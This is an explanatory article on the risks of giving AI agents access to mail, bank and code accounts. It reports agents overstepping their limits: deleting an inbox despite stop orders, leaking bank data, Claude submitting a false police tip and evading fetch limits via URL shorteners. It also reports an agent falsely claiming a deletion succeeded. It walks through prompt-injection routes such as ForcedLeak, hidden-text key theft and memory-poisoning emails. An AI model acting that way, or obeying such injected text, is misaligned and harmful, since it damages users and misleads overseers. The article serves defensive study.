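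Compaction is a plausible but incomplete explanation. It explains why the agent no longer had the order to wait, but not why an agent that was supposed to make suggestions deleted emails, or why three orders to stop had no effect. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue adds that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She suspected she had missed something but had not worked out what.

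Accounts also differ on how much it deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records an attempt to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, as saying Yue lost her entire inbox. Yue's posts describe rapid deletion but give no number.

Yue tested the agent on a practice inbox, but the fault appeared only with more text than that inbox contained. The same could happen to Dana if she tested her agent on twenty invoices, found no mistakes, and then connected it to a mailbox with nine years of correspondence. If she told it over WhatsApp to pay nothing until she was back from holiday, that instruction could fail as Yue's did.

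Another OpenClaw user, software engineer Chris Boyd, gave his agent access to iMessage to automate some tasks. It sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Boyd could not take back messages that people had already read, whereas deleted mail can sometimes be recovered from the trash or a backup.

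Shane Mac, a technology company's chief executive, connected his bank account to a personal finance agent, a Grok Bot from Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agent exposed his balances and spending in Slack, his company's staff chat service, after several agents had shared one cloud computer.

SpaceXSI had introduced shared agents for teams about a week earlier. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) says that each person's conversations with a shared bot stay private and that the bot keeps a separate context and memory for each user. Mac may have used a different arrangement, but in either case separate conversations offer limited protection if the agents can reach the same files and logins on one computer. A user who sees two agents with different names in separate chat windows may reasonably assume that neither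 can use the other's information.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. According to Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, sources at several banks also said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. Banks cannot easily verify this, because they can see a login and a transfer but not what the customer told the agent. They would have to rely on the customer's word, and a customer who regrets a payment has a reason to blame the agent. The reports are therefore good evidence that agents are using bank accounts, but weak evidence of how often agents act against instructions.

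### Unintended actions on real websites

AI companies' reports have an advantage over news stories because the companies can read complete records of what their models did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several cases from the company's tests and daily work. Across these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners, services that give a web page a second address, to evade limits in the tool it used to fetch pages.

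Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers largely cannot check its judgement of the impact.

More details of one case became public because the police spoke about it. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the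 page. The page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event. The police, who put the delay at two months, called it "unacceptable".

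In a separate case, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Southern (2026) adds in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases matter for people who delegate access because Claude had an ordinary task and nobody was trying to trick it. However, it was not using a customer's mailbox or bank account, and much of the activity took place in tests. It also matters that Anthropic took almost twelve weeks to report this one, even though it has the transcripts, the staff and a strong interest in finding such events. Dana has less to go on, because she sees only a chat history and what her agent tells her.

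### Five causes, and what narrower access would have changed

Most of these failures have one or more of five causes. Limiting the agent's access would have prevented some of the failures, depending on the kind of limit.

| Cause | Examples | Would narrower access have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong destination | Mac's balances in Slack, Boyd's messages, the emails that Ash and Jarvis disclosed | Often, if it separates private data from the channel |
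| Lost instruction | Yue's inbox | Yes, with read-only access |
| Disproportionate means | Ash's mail reset, scripts that never end | Yes, if it removes the drastic option |
| Working around a restriction | Claude's use of URL shorteners and its route to paid data | Only if it closes the other routes as well |
| False report of success | Ash's claim that the secret was gone | No |

An agent can send private information to the wrong place only if it can both read the information and reach that place. Mac's bank balances could not have reached his company's Slack if the agent with access to his bank account had run on its own computer, with no connection to Slack. This would have inconvenienced him very little, since he presumably didn't need to discuss his spending at work.

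The separation is harder for email. If Ash had been able to read only message headers, it could still have disclosed the 124 senders and subjects, but not the text of the nine emails. With the same limit, Jarvis could not have revealed the bank account number. But neither agent could then have summarised anyone's mail, which is a large part of what people want such agents for. Boyd's agent needed to send messages, so a limit on recipients or on the number of messages per hour would have helped more than a narrower scope.

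The police tip fits this category only loosely. It came from an exercise and reached a real police force, but Claude didn't confuse one recipient with another or lose an instruction, because nobody had written one about forms. A browser that could not submit anything would have prevented the tip but also made many of the example tasks impossible. Running the exercise on copies of web pages would have avoided that trade-off.

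**Lost instruction.** Yue's case is the clearest argument for narrower access. She wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. With a read-only token, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, whatever compaction did to her instruction. She relied instead on telling the agent to wait, and that instruction was stored in the part of the system most likely to lose it. Moving it to a workspace file would have made it last longer, but the agent could still have ignored or rewritten it.

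With read-only access, Yue would have had to delete the old mail herself or issue a stronger credential after checking the list. This is tedious for a large inbox and removes some of the benefit of having an agent. She could also have let the agent move messages to a folder from which she could restore them. But some mail services cannot grant permission to move messages without also granting permission to discard them, so this may require a program between the agent and the mailbox.

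Ash reset its email account partly because it had no tool for deleting a single message. It did have shell access, which let it delete the entire email setup. A user who responds by removing more small permissions but leaves the shell in place may make drastic actions like this one more likely.

With a tool for deleting single messages, Ash would probably have removed the secret and kept its mail working. It would still have deleted something from its owner's mailbox at an outsider's request, which is a separate problem. A time limit on background programs would have stopped the scripts for which Ash had set no stopping condition, and storage limits would have contained the growing memory files.

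In Anthropic's cases, somebody had already restricted access by limiting the fetch tool and requiring a token or a fee for the data, but Claude found another route. Restricting a single tool works poorly when an agent can combine several. The limit has to apply at a point that every route passes through, such as the network connection, or at the service that holds the data. Even then, the service's own defences may be weak, as they were on the server that Claude entered through a software flaw.

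The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes respected restrictions they could have bypassed. Jarvis was technically able to edit stored mail directly but kept to the approved interface, even when the researcher argued that the shared disk must be there to allow direct edits. Behaviour therefore varies between situations, and perhaps between models, so it is hard for a user to predict from one experience whether an agent will respect the next restriction.

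**False report of success.** Ash reported a deletion that had not happened. It also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept responding. In another conversation, it said a record was gone after removing the names from its memory files, although the conversation itself still contained them. Narrower access would have reduced the damage Ash could do but would not have made these statements accurate.

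A wrong report is more serious from an agent than from a chatbot because people act on it. If Dana's agent reports that it has paid a bill, she won't pay it herself. The report may also enter the agent's memory, so the agent starts the next day with a false description of its own work. The remedy is to check something independent of the agent's report, such as the bank's record of the payment. In Ash's case, the owner found the truth by looking at the mailbox on the provider's website, which took a minute, but the owner first needed a reason to look.

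### How often does it happen?

No published study seems to give a rate of such failures for agents in their users' own accounts. The available figures, from AI companies and government testers, differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they count different things.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. But the testers had asked the model to break into systems and had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the conditions were very different from those of an office agent that sorts invoices.

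Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

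Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because many of the transcripts came from settings where the model could not have reached the internet, and the search would not have counted an accident as small as a misdirected email. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts also missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found an incident from January in it.

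*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the figures closest to everyday use, which come from Anthropic's safety report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25% of cases, compared with 40 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. These tests used prefilling, in which the testers write the beginning of the model's output and let the model continue. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the models, but they don't predict how often a coding agent destroys something in normal work.

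Anthropic found far lower rates when it monitored actual use. According to hugobowne, the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may need hundreds for a day's work.

Suppose Dana's agent produces 200 completions a day, and each has a 0.01% chance of going around a restriction, the highest value that the published figure allows. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

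1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

Over a year, she should expect 200 × 365 × 0.0001 ≈ 7 of them. For unauthorised data transfers, the same calculation with 0.0002% gives about one every seven years. The true rates may be much lower, since the published figures are only upper limits. They may also be higher for an agent like Dana's, which uses a different harness and perhaps a weaker model, and because monitoring may miss some cases. The figures also don't distinguish a harmless detour from a deleted mailbox. To estimate the risk to a user, somebody would have to follow many ordinary agents for months, check their actions against mail and bank records, and note the harm from each mistake.

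## How can an outsider use an agent's access?

An outsider who wants something from Dana's accounts can steal a credential from her agent or get the agent to use it for him. The second method requires no break-in, because the mail or payment service receives every request from a program that Dana authorised. In *Agents of Chaos*, outsiders mostly succeeded by talking to the agents at length, but an attacker can also put his instructions in a single email and doesn't need to see a reply.

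### The confused deputy

The second method is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. So that the compiler could save these statistics to a file, staff let it write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records.

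Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which did allow it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. One obvious fix, blocking all customer output to the compiler's own directory, would have stopped some legitimate requests. Another, a list of forbidden files, would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare let programs specify which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

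Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing records would not have one for those records.

### Why an agent that reads mail is a harder case

A stranger who emails Dana's agent can give it a whole new task, whereas Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name and the compiler's code determined the rest. The model receives Dana's request, the agent's operating instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and models follow instructions in text. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

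Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixture of trusted and untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no equally strict separation. A developer can label the email as untrusted and train the model to respect the label, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

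People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer prohibits, such as instructions for making a weapon. Jailbreaking mainly embarrasses the developer, but prompt injection harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary of the morning's email.

Capabilities would only partly protect Dana. If her agent holds one capability for reading contracts and another for sending mail to any address, an attacker can inject an instruction to use both. She would be safer if the agent had very few powers while reading mail from a stranger.

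### Willison's three conditions, applied to Dana's agent

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Dana's agent meets each of these conditions in several ways.

| What the agent can reach | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailbox | Contracts, customer letters, password resets | Any incoming email | Sending mail |
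| Code repository | Unpublished code and any keys left in it | Outside packages and their documentation | Uploads to a place outsiders can read |
| Payment service | Balances and suppliers' details | References on incoming payments | References on outgoing payments |
| WhatsApp | Conversations with Dana | Messages from others, if the agent reads them | Messages and links |

An outsider can exploit an agent that has access only to Dana's mailbox. He could ask it to forward Dana's password reset emails to his own address and delete the originals, an example Willison also uses. An attack can also use several tools together. The agent might read the outsider's instruction in an email, find the data in the repository and send it out through a web request.

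Removing any one of the three conditions would stop the theft. Dana can't give up the private data, because the agent needs it to work, and she can't stop strangers from writing to her. That leaves the agent's ability to send data out, which Willison considers the easiest of the three to remove, but data can leave in many ways. When a program loads an image or opens a web page, it sends the address to the host server, and the address can contain stolen text. A link does the same if Dana clicks on it.

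An agent can leak data even when it messages only its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's inbox without approval, and those emails could include images from other websites, so opening an email sent data to those sites. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, describes this case from May 2026, in which the leaked data could include links for downloading the user's files without a login.

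The three conditions cover data theft but not every misuse of access. An outsider can forge a supplier's email and give a new account number for the small bills that Dana's agent pays on its own. The outsider then gets the payment without needing any private data. This fraud also works on human bookkeepers, so making agents better at resisting hidden instructions would not fully prevent it.

### A leak through a contact form

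Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security showed in 2025 how such an attack worked on AgentForce, an agent product from the business software company Salesforce. Willison's collection describes the route, which they named ForcedLeak:

1. The attacker fills in a company's public contact form, which creates a record of a possible customer in Salesforce. The text contains instructions for the agent.
2. An employee later asks the agent about this record.
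3. The agent reads the instructions along with the rest of the record and looks up the email addresses of other possible customers.
4. It ends its answer with an image whose web address contains those email addresses.
5. The employee's screen loads the image, and the attacker's server receives the email addresses.

Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted domains, but one of them had expired, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The demonstration shows that the route worked in a commercial product, but not that criminals used it.

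Other researchers have found similar gaps in lists of permitted destinations. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could by default connect only to certain sites, including Anthropic's own API. The firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files through that API with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Ayush Paul found a narrower gap in Anthropic's chat product, whose browsing tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter, and the model spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following links. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

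By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of such cases, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out instead of stopping the model from following the instructions. He warns that these fixes don't protect people who combine tools themselves, as Dana did when she connected three accounts to OpenClaw.

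### False instructions in memory

In a chatbot without memory, an injected instruction stops working when the conversation ends. A persistent agent may write the instruction into its memory and read it again in later sessions, where it looks like something the user said. For example, the agent might store a false note that Dana always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The note would have no effect until she asked for an export, perhaps weeks after the agent read the email.

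Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether one email can do this. Their attacker knows that an agent reads the mail and can practise on an imitation of that agent, but gets no feedback from the real one and doesn't know its model, settings or memory. The user sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and doesn't routinely check the memory files.

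The researchers trained a language model to write the attacker's emails. They sent each email through a real mail server to an inbox that also contained harmless messages. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and behaved differently because of it in a later session.

| Agent and model | Agent checks mail by itself | User asks it to check mail | User also asks what it did |
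| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 49 of 56 (87.5%) | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 1 of 56 (1.8%) |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 56 (71.4%) | 27 of 56 (48.2%) | 13 of 56 (23.2%) |

Both agents were more vulnerable when they checked the mail by themselves. The system may then decide not to message the user after a run, so the attacker has less to hide. An attacker therefore has the best chance against Dana's agent during the scheduled checks that make it useful while she is away.

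Asking the agent to report what it checked and what it did cut the attacks' success rate on OpenClaw from 75% to under 2%, though Zhang and colleagues emphasise that some attacks still stayed hidden. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in about 68% of these tests, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry.

The 56 cases were also preselected. The researchers started with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when inserted directly. They used 52 for training and the other 56 for the test. The results therefore show how well an email can plant a memory already known to change the agent's behaviour. An attacker with an arbitrary goal would probably succeed less often.

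Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who controls a document, web page or code repository that the user asks an assistant to read, but who has no access to the assistant's memory or to later conversations. The attack reused one pattern of text for different goals. The researchers tested 500 documents meant to plant a false preference or belief and 200 meant to affect the assistant's later actions. The table shows the share of attempts in which the assistant stored the false memory with its own memory tool.

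| Model | Preference or belief | Later actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

A stored memory has no effect until the system retrieves it and the model uses it. When a later request was on a related subject, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. The system rarely retrieved it for requests on unrelated subjects. The agents acted on a retrieved memory in 60 to 89% of the related tests that involved tools. When all the steps were combined and the memory manager chose what to retrieve, attacks on later actions succeeded 3 to 66% of the time for related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time for unrelated ones.

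The two studies' results for Sonnet 4.6 aren't directly comparable, because they used different agents and different false memories. The model stored only 6.5% of the action-related memories in one study but fell to 71.4% of the complete attacks in the other. The attackers also differed, which probably explains much of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues tried five simple hand-written attacks, none ever succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but emails from a model trained for the purpose usually did. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a better one.

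Instructions to the assistant can reduce the danger, though more for some models than others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write a warning against forming memories from outside documents. The warning cut the rate for false preferences to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When they let the attacker adapt to the warning, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero in both tests.

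### Malicious skills and stolen tokens

A skill is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of work, usually in a text file and sometimes with programs to run. An attacker who writes a skill has an easier job than one who emails the agent, because the user installed the skill for the agent to follow and the attacker doesn't have to pass off data as instructions. Any program included in the skill may also run with all the agent's rights on the computer.

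The malicious code can also be outside the skill, in a program the skill tells the agent to use. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download some files with a second program before running its tests. Such requests are ordinary in programming, but this second program steals data. The agent would have to judge whether the program is trustworthy, which human programmers also find difficult.

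An attacker who obtains a token no longer has to deceive the model. He can use the token from his own computer until it expires or someone revokes it, and neither training the model better nor monitoring the agent's chat more closely will stop him. A company that connects agents to other services may hold tokens for thousands of customers, so a single break-in could expose all of those tokens. The Model Context Protocol's rule that a token works at only one server limits where a thief can use it, but at that server he can do everything the token's scope permits.

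An outsider can also trick an agent into giving away credentials. In November 2025, PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel text on a web page that looked like a programming guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected access keys for Amazon's cloud service from the user's files and sent them to an outside site. Antigravity's file-reading tools had blocked access to the file with the keys, so the agent read it with a shell command. Willison advises letting coding agents see only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage.

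An attack on the coding tool Cline combined several of these methods. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, an attacker put instructions in the title of a problem report on GitHub, where an AI program sorted incoming reports. This led to the theft of the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and then to the release of a malicious package. AgentWiki is unsigned and relies on a post by Willison, so the details need some caution. But the case shows why a small firm should care about even a tool that only sorts messages, since the tool's credentials may let an attacker reach everyone who installs the firm's software.

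### Tests across several services

When an agent is connected to many services, a sequence of ordinary actions across them can cause harm, just as a single malicious email can. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, simulated 30 services with 914 tools to look for such sequences. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the client contact in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, exports the report and sends it. Every step is permitted, but someone has manipulated the link between the services, so an internal report leaves the company.

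Each of the four models was tested on 250 scenarios. Harm resulted in 7.6% of them for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. People checked all 192 harmful runs by hand and found no sign of cheating in the search. Injection was only one of twelve possible causes, which also included misused tools and failures of human oversight, so these rates don't measure injection alone. The search was also designed to find harm, so the figures don't predict how often it occurs in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, and it's unclear how this affected its score.

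Agents in real applications are also vulnerable. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack services on ten existing open-source applications, including an email assistant and a banking assistant. The attacks succeeded in 21.0 to 25.4% of runs, and separate software confirmed each success by checking what the agent had done. Together, the four services succeeded in only 18 of the 46 scenarios. The other 28 may have been secure, or the services may have failed to find their weaknesses. A company that buys such a test and gets a clean result faces the same uncertainty.

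Attackers can also spread their instructions over several steps. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places a series of plausible smaller requests in the pages and messages an agent reads, each seeming to follow from the last, instead of asking directly for the forbidden action. The paper tests this and other slow attacks with 644 test cases and finds that defences designed for a single message often fail. Most published success rates come from shorter attacks, so they may understate the danger to an agent that reads the same mailbox for months.

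### Can training solve prompt injection?

AI companies have made models much harder to trick in 2026. In February, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts to trick the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 tries.

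The Decoder reports that by July, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for injections hidden in material that an agent reads.

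The best evidence that the problem may be close to solved comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which software instead of the user approves or blocks actions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test three of its models in this mode, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

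Willison would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts, for example, that auto mode could stop the attack that uses his imagined software package. He also rejects the usual standard of success, because a determined attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. He thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions.

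OpenAI's results give some support to this caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models. In the August results, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, worked about 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material worked 3.77% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent Dana's agent 20 such emails would succeed at least once with probability

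1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 54%.

Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt against Opus 4.6 would have given attackers a 90% chance of at least one success well before the 20th try, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios evidently resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. The calculation that assumes independence is therefore too pessimistic for many inboxes, but it shows why a rate per attempt can greatly understate the risk from repeated attacks.

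OpenAI also designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed. It said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and in June 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Lockdown Mode isn't designed to stop malicious instructions from reaching the model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommends it for people at higher risk rather than everyone, because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

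The case for training is stronger than it was a year ago, and the memory studies can't refute it because they used models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. But the result of zero in 720 comes from Claude models running with auto mode in Claude Code, so it can't be credited to training alone, and it may not apply to the same model in OpenClaw. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when they changed only how the surrounding software presented documents and memory. Dana can't assume that her agent is as resistant as a developer found its own product to be.

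Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. That may be low enough for one user who receives one suspicious email, but an attacker can send the same email to 10,000 agents at almost no cost, and at that rate about 40 of them would follow its instructions. Those users' losses would depend on what their agents' credentials permit.

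## What happens to permission after the user has stopped watching?

In spring, Dana gave her agent standing permission to pay small bills. By autumn, one supplier has changed banks, the bookkeeper who used to glance over the payments has left, and Dana has promised her accountant that two people will see every bill. The agent still pays on Friday afternoons because nobody has changed its permission. A nightly backup program can also run for years on an old credential, but it does the same thing every night. Dana's agent chooses new actions, so the permission now covers bills and circumstances she couldn't have considered when she gave it.

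Most access systems assume that a person is present, or at least has an open session, when a program acts for them. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe two problems with this assumption for agents that run periodically. Nobody is there to judge the circumstances when a run begins, and the organisation's rules may have changed since the last run.

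In 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, published South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee with equipment, accounts and benefits. Tokens tied to one person's session don't suit this work, so the agent needs a lasting identity, separate from that of the user who started the task. But anyone who takes over the agent's identity can act across several company systems for a long time.

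### Expired, stale and withdrawn permission

A token can expire while the permission behind it continues, and a permission can outlive its purpose while every token remains valid.

| What has happened | Example | Does the service refuse the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token has expired | The mailbox token runs out after an hour | Yes, until the harness gets a new one with its refresh token |
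| The purpose is stale | The agent can still read contracts for an audit that ended in June | No |
| Someone has withdrawn the grant | Dana removes the agent in her mail settings | Yes, once the mail service applies the change |

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies access that outlasts its purpose in coding agents, which often keep access for a whole task although they need it for only one part. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, follows a written contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later and which events end a temporary permission. When such an event occurs, PORTICO removes the access from the model's options and rejects attempts to reuse it.

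In a controlled test, the PORTICO monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after its purpose had ended. A second monitor that granted the same access at the same moments, but never revoked it, allowed all ten. Task success was the same with both monitors, so revoking access didn't reduce it in these tasks. The test didn't measure how often agents misuse old access in practice.

Coding tasks often have a convenient end point, such as a passing test. "Look after the small bills" has none, so Dana would have to choose one herself, such as a date or the end of a supplier's contract.

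### One laptop, two helpers

Suppose Dana asks her agent to buy one laptop for a new employee. The agent passes the job to two helper agents and allows each of them to buy one laptop. Both do, so they exceed Dana's limit even though each helper stayed within its own. Zhou and Zhang use a case like this to show why checking each credential separately isn't enough.

A shared reservation prevents this:

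1. A record that both helpers must use shows one laptop available.
2. Helper A asks to buy it. The system checks the record and reserves the laptop for A in one indivisible step, which leaves zero.
3. Helper B asks and gets a refusal.
4. Helper A places the order with a fixed identifier. When the shop confirms it, the system marks the laptop as bought.

If checking and reserving were separate steps, both helpers could see one laptop available before either had reserved it. If A gets no reply and repeats the order, a shop that recognises the identifier won't sell it a second laptop. Ordinary software repeats the same request, but an agent that gets no reply may split the order or try another shop, which has no way to recognise the repeat.

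Lost replies can also cause overspending even when the helpers' limits add up correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how. If Dana had wanted two laptops and each helper could buy one, the sequence would look like this.

| Event | If a timeout frees the reservation | If the reservation stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helper B buys a laptop | 1 bought | 1 bought |
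| Helper A orders one, but the shop's reply gets lost | Outcome unknown | Outcome unknown |
| A's time limit passes | The system lets B use A's share | A's share stays reserved |
| B tries to buy another laptop | 2 bought | The system refuses |
| The shop completes A's original order | 3 bought | 2 bought |

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang require the following balance at all times:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

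"In transit" is budget moving from one agent to another, and "quarantined" is budget for orders that a helper has sent but whose outcome is unknown. "Committed" means spent, and "forfeited" means given up because nobody can establish what happened. After A's time limit passes, one laptop is committed, one is quarantined and the other terms are zero, so the total still equals the two that Dana issued. The quarantined laptop becomes available again only if the order is proven to have failed. A second condition requires every real purchase to match exactly one entry, because the balance would be meaningless if orders could bypass it.

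This makes the limit safe but can block useful work. If the shop never clarifies what happened, Dana's agent can't use that part of the budget again, even if no laptop arrives. The design also depends on every order passing through a trusted gateway. Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, which explores possible sequences of events, and with two programs that crashed at chosen moments. The limit held in every sequence they tried, but they did not test it with real shops or payment services.

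### Revoking access in the middle of a payment

At 11:25 on Friday, Dana's agent submits a large payment to a supplier, and the payment service doesn't respond. While the agent waits, Dana reads about a security flaw in OpenClaw and revokes the agent's access to all her accounts. She still doesn't know whether the payment went through. If she assumes it failed and pays the supplier herself, she may pay twice.

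Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed.

| Operation | Does revocation stop it? | What Dana can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading more mail | Yes | Nothing further needed |
| Retrying the payment | Yes | Nothing further needed |
| The payment already submitted | No | Ask the service for its status and, if possible, cancel it |
| Using data the agent has already saved | No | Delete the data or restrict its use |
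| Data already delivered to someone | No | Ask the recipient to delete it |

Some services can cancel a submitted request, some can recognise a duplicate, and some can report whether the request went through. Dana first needs to find out whether the request went through. Duplicate detection would make an authorised retry safe, but it might not show whether the first attempt worked. She may get a refund for a mistaken payment, but she can't undo the disclosure of her customer list. Revoking the agent's access also doesn't remove false instructions from its memory, and they can take effect again if she reconnects the accounts.

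A long-running agent can leave work behind after it is shut down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that looks complete because a service has confirmed the cancellation, the agent's token no longer works and its program has stopped. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there can still act on it.

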